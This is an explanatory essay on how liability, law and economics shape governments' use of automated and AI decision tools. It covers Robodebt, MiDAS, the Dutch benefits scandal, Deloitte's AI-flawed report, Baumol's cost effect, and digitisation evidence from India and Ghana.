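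A public body may not have to honour the automated messages it sends. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter saying that he could clear his debt, including interest, with a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. In 2018 the Full Federal Court ruled for the office, two judges to one, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

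Immunity protects a government from paying damages, but it does little for an official's reputation. An official whose tool wrongly cuts off a disabled person's income can still face an inquiry, bad press and a stalled career.

### The official's choice in numbers

In an invented example, a tool produces a benefit worth 20 per case but gets one case in a hundred wrong, at a cost of 500 each time. The expected loss is 5 per case, so the net benefit is 15 per case.

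A person who uses it for their own affairs gets the whole benefit and bears the whole loss. They compare 20 with 5 and adopt it. Most of an official's 20 goes to the department's budget and to claimants who get a quicker answer. An official who gets credit for a tenth of the benefit and blame for the whole loss compares 2 with 5, and refuses. In general, the official adopts the tool only if:

share of credit × benefit > share of blame × error rate × cost of an error

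With a tenth of the credit, the official would adopt AI if its error rate fell below 0.4 per cent, or if they took less than 40 per cent of the blame. More accurate models could therefore overcome some of this reluctance without a change in the law, though halving the error rate to 0.5 per cent would not be enough.

| Who decides | Benefit they count | Loss they count | Choice | Overall effect per case |
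|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using the tool for their own case | 20 | 5 | Adopt | +15 |
| Official with a tenth of the credit and all the blame | 2 | 5 | Refuse | 0 |
| The same official, with a check that costs 4 per case and catches 80% of errors | 1.6 | 1 | Adopt | +15 |
| Department that keeps the whole saving and bears a tenth of the loss, with a tool that errs in 10% of cases | 20 | 5 | Adopt | −30 |

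In this example the check costs exactly as much as it saves, so the tool's overall value stays at 15. But the check makes the official willing to adopt the tool, and it cuts the number of people with a wrong decision from ten in a thousand to two.

The department in the last row makes the opposite mistake and adopts a harmful tool, because the savings appear in its own budget while claimants bear most of the loss. Strong immunity makes this more likely. A government can therefore run reckless programmes even when its officials are timid.

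The model leaves out the mistakes that staff already make. If unaided staff get 2 per cent of cases wrong, the tool would halve the errors, but an official who takes the blame only for the tool's errors would still refuse it. The model also treats errors as independent, but a faulty program repeats the same mistake in every case the fault affects, while officials' mistakes vary. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* records that Deakin Law School made a similar point to a Senate inquiry, arguing that violations that might otherwise affect a few people become systemic.

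### Reasons and appeals

People can't properly challenge a decision if they don't know the basis for it. American federal agencies generally have to state their grounds briefly when they deny a written request. Since the Supreme Court's 1970 ruling in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, officials have also had to offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but legislation requires them for many decisions, including those on benefits. Private firms usually don't have to explain their decisions to customers, with exceptions such as American lenders that refuse credit.

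A PIP decision letter sets out how many points the claimant scored for each activity, such as preparing food, and why. A program built from fixed rules can print the rule it applied, but a language model can write a fluent explanation that may not describe what led to the result. Professor Jie Lu told the Senate inquiry that generative AI can also produce different content from the same input.

Another witness, Anton van den Hengel, argued that bias in AI is easier to find and correct than bias in people. That seems right for testing, because an auditor can run ten thousand files through a model and change only the claimant's sex, which nobody can do with a caseworker. But a claimant could not learn from the results why she scored two points instead of four. The Law Council of Australia told the inquiry that people need a meaningful explanation of how the AI worked, not just a notice that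 someone used it.

An official who signs a letter drafted by AI has to check the reasons against the file, which uses up some of the time the draft saved.

### Limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, restricts decisions made entirely by computer that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *UK data reforms unpacked*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, describes the rule as largely a prohibition. The rule has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to, and even then the person generally has safeguards, such as a right to human intervention.

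An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person approve the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court ruled, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian arm, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

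Britain kept Article 22 after Brexit but replaced it with a looser regime on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now generally make wholly automated decisions if they tell people about the decisions, let them contest the results and provide human intervention.

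The change will probably help banks more than benefits offices. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that stricter rules remain for "special category" data, which includes the health information that makes up most of a PIP file. To automate a decision fully with such data, an organisation still needs the person's explicit consent, or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. DWP may already have the legal basis, because the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. The law may therefore let DWP automate more benefit decisions than it does now, though the department would have to defend doing so under the data protection rules.

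The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on how AI is used. It treats AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with AI used in areas like employment, education and policing. Suppliers must manage the risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. An agency that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it, keep logs and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of such a system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

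The duties on suppliers and users were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone systems like these is 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2028. The delay gives agencies more time, but an agency that buys a system now has to guess how regulators will interpret duties that nobody has yet enforced.

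In Australia, an agency may need an Act of Parliament before it can automate a decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision itself.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal

The best-known failures of automated benefit decisions did not involve language models. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the Dutch tax office used a risk-scoring algorithm.

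Robodebt, which began in 2015, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual tax records. Where the two differed, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and so to owe money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the findings by the financial regulator APRA.

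The robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission. The government refunded or cancelled debts, and people who joined a class action received about A$112 million in 2022. The commission then uncovered evidence that their lawyers had not seen, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that about 125,000 claimants will share it. Claimants who want an individual assessment may wait until mid-2028 or later, 13 years after the scheme began. The government admits no liability, according to the Federal Court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

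Some officials also had to answer personally for their conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) reports that two of the six people the Royal Commission referred engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

Robodebt's main fault was that its averaging rule had no legal basis as proof of a debt. Under the older process, a compliance officer looked at each case and could ask for payslips before raising a debt. The automated scheme sent out the debts and left people to disprove them.

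The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) ran without adequate review from October 2013 to August 2015. It looked for unemployment claimants whose reported earnings didn't match their employers' records, and it could spread their income over weeks when they had not worked. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount.

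In a review completed in 2017, Michigan re-examined 40,195 fraud findings that the system had made alone and found 85 per cent of them wrong. In another 22,589 cases with some human involvement, 44 per cent were wrong. Involving staff seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But the 44 per cent error rate suggests that many staff approved the system's answer instead of investigating.

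The state refunded about $21 million, and claimants sued for the harm it had caused them. Michigan argued that they could not claim damages from the state. In July 2022, after seven years of litigation, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could. The state agreed to pay $20 million that autumn.

The Dutch scandal ran longer and had more human involvement. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over small mistakes. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

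The tax office's algorithm was only part of the cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (NL Times, 2024) attributes the scandal to it. The algorithm helped choose which parents to investigate, but officials then made the accusations under a severe reading of the law. A parliamentary committee found in 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part (*‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, DutchNews.nl, 2020). Reviewers who apply the same harsh rule as the software will not catch its errors, and for years even the courts did not protect these parents.

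Redress has cost far more than the other two remedies. By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. The operation had cost €6.9 billion, of which only about €1.7 billion was this basic compensation. The rest includes payments for further losses, debt relief, municipal support and administration.

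The remedy has its own delays and errors. Courts had ordered the recovery agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, according to the government's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The agency also reversed its decisions on 14,805 parents whom it had not recognised as victims at a first, quicker check. NL Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that about 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Officials had assumed that the letter records were incomplete and believed parents who said they had never received a letter.

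### The Deloitte refund

Generative AI has already caused errors in government work. The best-documented Australian case involved a consultant's report rather than a decision about a person. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book that did not exist. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes other invented references and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

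In a revised version of the review, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service. The department said the review's substance still stood. In an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". CFO Dive reported that the firm refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22 per cent of the contract's original value.

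The department had a contract with Deloitte, a single, solvent supplier that cared about its reputation, and it got some money back within three months of the first reports. Robodebt's victims had none of these advantages. Even so, the department got its refund only because an outsider who happened to know his colleague's work noticed the errors, which neither Deloitte nor the department had caught before publication.

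### Caution as a fault and as a protection

The model supports critics of official caution such as Forethought and Lewis, and real incentives are probably even more lopsided than those in the model. Nobody holds officials responsible for harm caused by an old, slow process. If a PIP claimant waits an extra two months because the office refused a tool that would have helped, the claimant has no error to appeal against.

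A PIP claimant cannot apply to another state, whereas a passenger who dislikes Air Canada's chatbot can fly with another airline. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* argues that essential public services should meet a higher standard of privacy for AI. If people can't easily get damages after a wrong decision, caution beforehand is one of their few protections.

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey go further, arguing that AI wears away expertise, decision-making structures and human connection even when it works as intended, according to the summary in Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. On this view, an accurate tool could still do harm that no calculation of errors would include. But the claim is too broad, since software that helps an official find the relevant page in a long medical file might leave more time for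 judgement.

Both sides have a point, but it matters more whether governments are cautious about the right uses. DWP staff need a board's approval before asking a chatbot to summarise a claimant's letter. In November 2025, Australia made an automated tool compulsory for classifying older people's care needs, and assessors could not override results they thought were wrong. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review. The two countries' rules serve different purposes, so the comparison is loose, but a summary that an official checks is much less dangerous than a funding decision that no official can change.

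Refusals by software also call for more caution than approvals, because a wrong approval loses the state some money, while a wrong refusal may leave the claimant unable to pay the rent. An office could let a tool approve clear cases and send every proposed refusal to an official, provided the office does not later make claimants repay money it approved by mistake.

### What liability reform could change

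A government could move blame from officials to agencies by protecting staff who followed an approved process and compensating people harmed by a tool from the agency's own budget. In the model, an official whose share of the blame fell below 40 per cent would adopt the useful tool. A department that had to bear the whole loss from the tool that errs in 10 per cent of cases would weigh a gain of 20 against a loss of 50 and refuse it. Protecting officials without making the agency pay would correct their timidity but would not deter the agency from adopting harmful tools.

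Contracts can pass some of the cost to suppliers, as Deloitte's refund shows, but suppliers usually cap their liability or charge more for accepting it. New EU product liability rules will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026. They cover harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a wrongly refused benefit would not normally count. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

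Clearer law might also help agencies that hesitate because they don't know what it permits. For example, Schmitz and colleagues recommend clarifying which measures against AI-driven surges in requests would be lawful.

Rules may change little if nobody enforces them. The Royal Commission recommended clear routes to review, plain explanations of automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the government accepted these recommendations but has not carried them out, and that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to do so in September 2026. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own framework. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reviewed 23 agencies with legal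 authority to automate decisions and found that only 17 per cent disclosed doing so.

Liability also works only once someone finds the error, and many people who receive an official debt notice pay it. The Law Council suggested random human audits, which don't depend on a complaint. Checking 20 of the fraud findings that MiDAS made on its own would, on average, have turned up 17 mistakes. But if a tool errs in 1 per cent of cases, an auditor would need to check about 300 random cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one error.

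## Baumol's cost effect in public services

Checking 300 benefit decisions by hand will take an auditor about as many hours twenty years from now as it does today, but each hour will cost more if wages rise. William Baumol explained in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) why this happens to many services at once. When productivity grows quickly in some parts of an economy and slowly in others, the slow parts become steadily more expensive relative to the rest, even if nobody in them does anything wrong. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

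### The two-sector model

Baumol divided economic activities by the role that labour plays in them. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting the hours. In other activities the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes five musicians two and a half hours of labour in total, and people judge a school partly by how few pupils it has per teacher. Baumol expected only occasional productivity gains in such activities, though he called the difference between the two groups a matter of degree.

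His model has two sectors that pay the same wage, and it ignores all costs except labour. Say output per worker grows at a rate r in the fast sector and s in the slow one (Baumol set s to zero). The cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker, so after t years:

cost in slow sector / cost in fast sector = starting ratio × ((1 + r) / (1 + s))^t

The wage appears in both sectors' costs, so it cancels out of their ratio. The slow sector's relative cost therefore grows by roughly r − s a year however fast wages rise, as long as they rise at the same rate in both sectors. Baumol thought that in the long run they would, because workers can change jobs.

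Suppose a benefits caseworker earns £30,000 a year and decides 100 cases, so each decision costs £300. Wages rise by 3 per cent a year, in line with productivity in the rest of the economy, while the caseworker's output rises by 0.5 per cent a year. After 20 years the caseworker earns about £54,200 and decides 110 cases, so each decision costs about £490. Manufactured goods cost the same as before, because productivity in manufacturing has risen as fast as wages. Relative to those goods, a decision costs 1.63 times as much as it did at the start.

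People may respond to the rising cost of a service by buying less of it. Baumol's extreme example was the stately home, which even the wealthy could no longer afford to run. But if people want the service to grow in step with everything else, ever more workers have to move into the slow sector, and overall economic growth gradually falls towards zero. If a fifth of workers start in a sector with no productivity growth and the productivity of the rest grows by 3 per cent a year, overall growth drops from 2.4 per cent to about 2.1 per cent in 20 years.

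Baumol was thinking of American cities, which spent most of their budgets on schools, police, hospitals and similar services. Reforming mayors took office expecting waste and corruption, and could not explain the deficits they found instead. Baumol called rising municipal costs "a trend for which no man and no group should be blamed".

### Twenty years of unequal growth

AI could change both growth rates. Public services produce about 20 per cent of British GDP, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, and the table below starts with the same share of workers in them. The table assumes that people want public services to grow at the same rate as everything else.

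| Productivity growth, rest of economy | Productivity growth, public services | Relative cost of public services after 20 years | Share of workers in public services after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.63 times | 29% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.40 times | 38% |
| 5% | 3% | 1.47 times | 27% |

If AI speeds up the rest of the economy but not public services, the relative cost of public services more than doubles, even though no office has become less efficient. To keep costs rising no faster than in the top row, public services would need productivity growth of about 2.5 per cent a year, five times their starting rate.

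A single improvement offsets rising costs only temporarily. If officials spent all of the 26 minutes a day they reported saving with Copilot on casework, output would rise by about 6 per cent, enough to offset the cost growth in the top row for about two and a half years. Slowing the effect permanently requires a gain every year. Better models might make that possible, but offices would have to keep changing how they work to use them.

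### Evidence from industries and public services

William Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested these ideas on American industry data from 1948 to 2001. Industries with stagnant technology clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Their growing share of the economy also tended to lower overall productivity growth.

Jochen Hartwig's *What drives health care expenditure?* (2008) used data from 19 rich countries and found that health spending rises when wages grow faster than productivity, as Baumol's model implies. Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok argued in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019) that the rising price of skilled labour explains the cost of American health care and education better than administrative bloat does. Health spending also rises because richer and older populations want more care.

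British statistics cover productivity in government services directly. The growth of 0.2 per cent a year between 1997 and 2019 that Esnaashari and colleagues cite comes from an experimental ONS estimate published in November 2023. Average annual growth was 0.9 per cent in healthcare and close to zero in education and social care, while productivity in public order and safety (courts, prisons, probation and fire services) fell by 1.4 per cent a year. ONS has since improved its methods, which raised its estimates for that period. Its newer series shows average growth of 0.7 per cent a year in the decade to 2019. Some of the difference comes from the choice of years, because productivity drifted down until 2010 and then recovered.

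The latest full annual figures, which ONS published in March 2026, vary a lot between services.

| Service | Share of public service spending, 2023 | Productivity growth, 2023 | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 38.6% | 2.8% | −7.7% |
| Education | 16.3% | 1.9% | −4.4% |
| Police | 3.8% | 2.1% | +2.6% |
| Social security administration | 1.5% | 10.6% | +18.1% |
| Tax administration | 0.7% | −2.5% | −7.8% |
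| All public services | 100% | 1.4% | −4.1% |

Provisional ONS estimates from November 2026 put productivity growth at 0.7 per cent in 2024 and 0.5 per cent in 2025, which left productivity 2.9 per cent below its 2019 level. Productivity grew by 0.3 per cent in the year to June 2026. These figures are uncertain. ONS had previously estimated growth of 0.9 per cent for 2025, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the current 2025 estimate runs from −1.9 to 2.9 per cent.

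Productivity has also grown slowly in the rest of the British economy. According to the Productivity Commission's *Productivity in the UK Evidence Review* (2023), output per hour across the whole economy grew by about 3.6 per cent a year in the three decades after the Second World War and 2.1 per cent in the next three, but by only 0.2 per cent from 2007 to 2019. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that it was 0.4 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Output per hour and public service productivity are different measures, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. The Baumol effect requires a sector with fast productivity growth, and Britain has hardly had one since 2007. We therefore doubt that the effect explains much of the recent pressure on British public services, though it could return if AI set off a boom in private firms.

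Measured productivity in social security administration, the service closest to the PIP office, has grown by an average of 3.9 per cent a year since 2018, so the service does not look stagnant. In 2023 it used 7.4 per cent less labour and other inputs, probably because it kept fewer temporary staff, and produced 2.4 per cent more output. But ONS says most of that extra output came from Universal Credit, largely because people were moving to it from older benefits, so it is hard to know how much the work itself improved.

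### Why public output is hard to measure

A firm's sales show what customers will pay for its products, and the firm can usually charge more for a better product. Most public services have no price, so for many of them the Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts activities, such as operations or benefit claims, and weights each by what it costs to provide.

Suppose an office handles 1,000 simple claims at £50 each and 100 appeals at £500 each, so that claims and appeals each account for half of its output. If better first decisions cut the number of appeals by 10 per cent, claimants are better off, but the office's measured output falls by 5 per cent. Its productivity also falls unless it moves the spare staff to other work.

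ONS adjusts its measures of some services for quality to limit such distortions. It uses survival rates, waiting times and patient surveys for healthcare, and exam results for schools. For social security it uses DWP's rates of fraud and error, so a longer wait for a PIP decision would not lower measured quality. Outcomes are also an imperfect guide to what a service achieved. The Productivity Institute's *Public Sector Productivity Measurement* notes that pupils' results depend on their homes, motivation and mental health as well as their schools.

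For over a third of public service output, ONS assumes that output equals inputs, which makes productivity growth zero by definition. Immigration is one such service. Its inputs rose by 20.6 per cent in 2023, mainly because of demand for asylum services, so its official output rose by the same amount. If the Home Office used AI to decide twice as many visa applications with the same staff, measured productivity would not rise.

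Stephen Aldridge observed in notes for a talk that most countries measure public sector output by inputs alone. Britain measures more than that. In countries that measure only inputs, official statistics could not show whether AI had made government more productive. Some of the apparent stagnation of public services everywhere reflects an assumption that statisticians had to make.

### Slow adoption and rising costs

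Slow adoption of AI can cause the cost effect. If firms redesign their work around AI and agencies don't, the gap in productivity growth widens, and so does the gap in cost. The cost effect can also slow adoption, because rising staff costs take up money that an agency could have spent on new systems.

An office with a budget of 100 might spend 90 on staff and 10 on software, training and redesign. Suppose its caseload stays the same and its budget rises by 2 per cent a year, while staff costs rise by 2.5 per cent, as in the top row of the table of growth rates. It would have 6.8 left for improvement after ten years and 1.5 after twenty. The office would then adopt AI slowly because it was short of money, partly as a result of its slow productivity growth. If its budget grew by half a percentage point more each year, it could keep spending a tenth of it on improvement.

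Money alone doesn't free a public agency from Baumol's cost effect. Esnaashari and colleagues point out that Britain ran digital transformation programmes for two decades while measured productivity barely grew. An agency that cannot turn new software into faster decisions will have slow productivity growth.

Higher labour costs also give managers a reason to automate. American manufacturers had this reason in the 1920s, when wages rose steeply just as they were rebuilding their factories around electric motors. Factory owners kept the money they saved on labour, whereas public managers may lose any savings from next year's budget. In an essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond expects local governments to face a severe cost effect and either absorb it or adopt AI. But governments can also let queues lengthen, tighten eligibility or leave more of the paperwork to claimants,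 none of which requires an upfront investment.

British experience offers some support for the idea that budget pressure raises productivity. The ONS found that inputs grew faster than output before 2010, when spending was rising quickly, and more slowly than output in the leaner years afterwards. The later gains could reflect better working methods, but they could also reflect postponed repairs or staff working harder, which can't go on indefinitely. Pressure can also produce bad automation. The Australian government introduced Robodebt to save money, partly by removing the officials who used to check each debt.

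### Whether a richer country can pay

In Baumol's model, people can have more public services even as those services become relatively more expensive. In the middle row of the table of growth rates, public services cost 2.4 times as much relative to other things, yet people have about 2.07 times as much of both public services and everything else. In the top row, they have only 1.60 times as much of both. The services cost more because the rest of the economy has become so productive, and that productivity also provides the income to pay for them.

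If people wanted only today's quantity of public services, the share of workers needed to supply it would fall from 20 to about 18 per cent over the 20 years. The pressure on the state comes from people usually wanting better services as they get richer, and from taxes that don't keep up with incomes. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1972), a one-page comment on Baumol's article, argues that a city's finances deteriorate even at an unchanged level of service if its tax revenue grows more slowly than income. Baumol noted that cities compete for residents and firms, so none can keep raising its tax rates alone. A national government has more room, but one that relies on taxing wages could run into the same problem if AI moved income from workers to the owners of capital.

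Even when a country can afford a service, some of its people may not be able to. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) considers what to do when poorer people cannot afford personal services whose prices keep rising. If a government lets a public service decline because it has become expensive, people who can afford a private one will buy it.

### Services that people want from people

Some services would get worse if staff spent fewer hours on them. A school that puts 50 pupils in each class raises its measured productivity, unless exam results fall far enough to cancel the gain, but few parents would want classes that large. People may also want a nurse, a teacher or a judge to be human even when a machine could do parts of the job just as well. For these services, a rising relative cost is the price of something people value, and slow adoption of AI isn't a failure.

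Someone claiming Personal Independence Payment, a UK disability benefit, may want to speak to a person, especially at a tribunal, but few claimants care how many hours an official spent searching a medical file. Baumol wrote when computers could calculate but not read a letter, and he listed social services, along with the police and hospitals, among the activities that resist productivity growth. Language models can work on the reading and writing in these services, which he had reason to think would always need the same amount of labour. AI may therefore raise productivity most in some of the services that earlier technology helped least.

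That would help the whole budget only slightly, because social security and tax administration together account for just 2.2 per cent of British public service spending. If AI made both free, the saving would cover less than a year of the cost growth in the top row. Health and education take 55 per cent. The gain there depends on how much time doctors, nurses and teachers spend on paperwork, and whether they can use the time they save to see more patients or teach better.

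### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat production as a set of tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. Doing much more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. As automated tasks become cheap, their share of spending falls and the share going to tasks still done by people rises. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". The same logic may explain why a century and a half of automation has not made growth explode or pushed workers' share of income towards zero.

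Their argument also applies inside a single public service. Suppose that deciding a claim takes ten equally costly tasks, and AI makes nine of them a hundred times cheaper. The cost falls from 10 units to 1.09, a saving of 89 per cent. But the remaining human task now makes up 92 per cent of the cost, so the Baumol effect returns and the cost of a claim rises almost as fast as wages, though from a much lower level. If AI takes over only three of the ten tasks, the saving is 30 per cent, and the cost growth in the top row would wipe that out in about 15 years.

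Economists disagree about how long hard tasks will hold back growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a similar model to American history and found that growth would accelerate slowly, leaving output in 2040 only about 4 per cent higher than otherwise. A model fitted to past automation may underestimate the effect of systems that improve as quickly as today's AI. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers could eventually do all economically valuable work. In that case, the economy automates every task that growth depends on, and people keep only work that isn't essential to growth. Wages stop following productivity and settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

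Under Restrepo's result, a caseworker's pay would stop rising with output elsewhere, which would remove the link that Baumol's effect depends on. The result describes a distant limit that public services may approach later than firms do. Some of their tasks will stay with people, however capable the software becomes, because the law requires a human decision or voters want one.

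## What earlier digitisation did for state capacity

Public services can hold down Baumol's cost effect only if new technology keeps raising staff productivity, so it matters how much earlier technology raised it. Since the 2000s governments have moved payments, tax returns, tenders and welfare claims onto computers, and in several countries researchers have compared offices that got a new system with similar offices that did not. Some of the gains were large, but in other places the new system cut off people entitled to help or failed to pay the government's own staff.

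### Paying workers in rural India

India's rural employment guarantee entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Officials could steal from it by claiming wages for days nobody had worked or for workers who did not exist. Andhra Pradesh, a southern state that then had 85 million people, tried to stop this with Smartcards linked to fingerprints. A locally hired bank employee checked each worker's identity in the village and handed over the cash.

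For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, switched to the cards. After two years, only about half of payments in the early subdistricts used them. The researchers still compared all the early subdistricts with all the late ones, so their results include places where the rollout had stalled.

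Workers in the early subdistricts got their wages roughly six to ten days sooner. Household earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent, while the government spent no more on it. *Leakage*, the share of spending that never reaches workers, fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 per cent, which implies a drop from about 31 rupees in every 100 to about 18. The reduction was worth an estimated $38.5 million a year, against a cost of about $4 million. The share of households that had worked on the scheme also rose, by 7 percentage points from 42 per cent, probably because officials could no longer claim wages for work that was never done and had to provide real work instead.

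The state had changed two things at once, the route the money took and the way workers proved who they were. In villages that switched to the new route, payments sped up for everyone, including people without a card, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This suggests that the reorganisation produced the speed and the fingerprint checks reduced the theft, though the comparison is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise who got a card within a village. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* also acknowledges that Andhra Pradesh was better run than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project.

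Bihar, a much poorer state, targeted theft further up the chain. Before the reform, village councils received wage money in advance, spent it, and asked two higher tiers of government for more. They entered the workers' names in a public database only later, by which time a worker might have moved away or forgotten the job. Under the reform, a council got money only after an official had entered the names of the workers to be paid. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, tested this in a randomised experiment across 195 blocks (groups of villages) with 33 million people.

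Spending fell by 24 per cent in the blocks with the new system. An independent household survey found no fall in the work people did or the wages they received, so most of the missing spending had probably been theft. Other records support this: fewer of the listed workers were missing from the census, and the median official declared 14 per cent less wealth. One of the researchers had run Bihar's rural development department and helped design the reform, but this worries us less because the evidence comes from several sources.

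Workers did wait longer for their money, because officials now had to type in the names first and many lacked the equipment or skills to do it. Officials who disliked the reform lobbied against it, and the state dropped it after seven months. By then the only visible data showed lower spending and slower payments, which those officials could present as proof that the programme was collapsing, and the household survey came too late to be used against that claim.

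The full results later helped India's rural development ministry argue for a national version. Labour spending fell by 19 per cent where this version was introduced, and stayed lower for several years. Banerjee and colleagues had less data on the national reform, so this figure alone can't show how much of the fall came from less theft and how much from lost work.

A third Indian state, Jharkhand, first required shops to check customers' fingerprints before selling them subsidised food, then used the sales records to decide how much grain each shop should get. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) report in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply to an earlier summary of the findings, Drèze and colleagues stood by a diagnosis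 of "pain without gain" and gave little weight to the short period in which the state cut shops' supplies. In a later summary of their work in both states, Muralidharan and colleagues put safeguards first among their five recommendations.

### Collecting taxes

The first problem for a property tax collector in Ghana is finding the property. In the average district only 27 per cent of properties are numbered and on a named street, and collectors deliver 43 per cent of the tax bills. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, gave tablets with a live map to 28 of the 56 collectors in Madina, a municipality near Accra. All 56 worked for six weeks in 2021 with similar stacks of bills and earned an 8 per cent commission.

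| Average per collector | With tablet | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills delivered | 102 | 81 | +27% |
| Tax collected (Ghanaian cedis) | 1,685 | 829 | +103% |

Collections rose almost four times as much as deliveries, which is odd because the map contained nothing about who was able or willing to pay. Dzansi and colleagues think the collectors used the time they saved to go back to households, talk for longer, and learn which ones had money and knew about the tax. To check this, the researchers modelled how a collector divides up the day. The model predicted a 46 per cent rise in collections if collectors had the tablet but didn't change how they spent their time, and a 77 per cent rise if they could rearrange it. The second figure is closer to the actual rise but still below it.

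The tablets did not make the collectors more honest; if anything, bribes rose. The experiment was also small and took place in an area richer and more urban than most of Ghana, and the researchers did not count the cost of building the digital map of properties.

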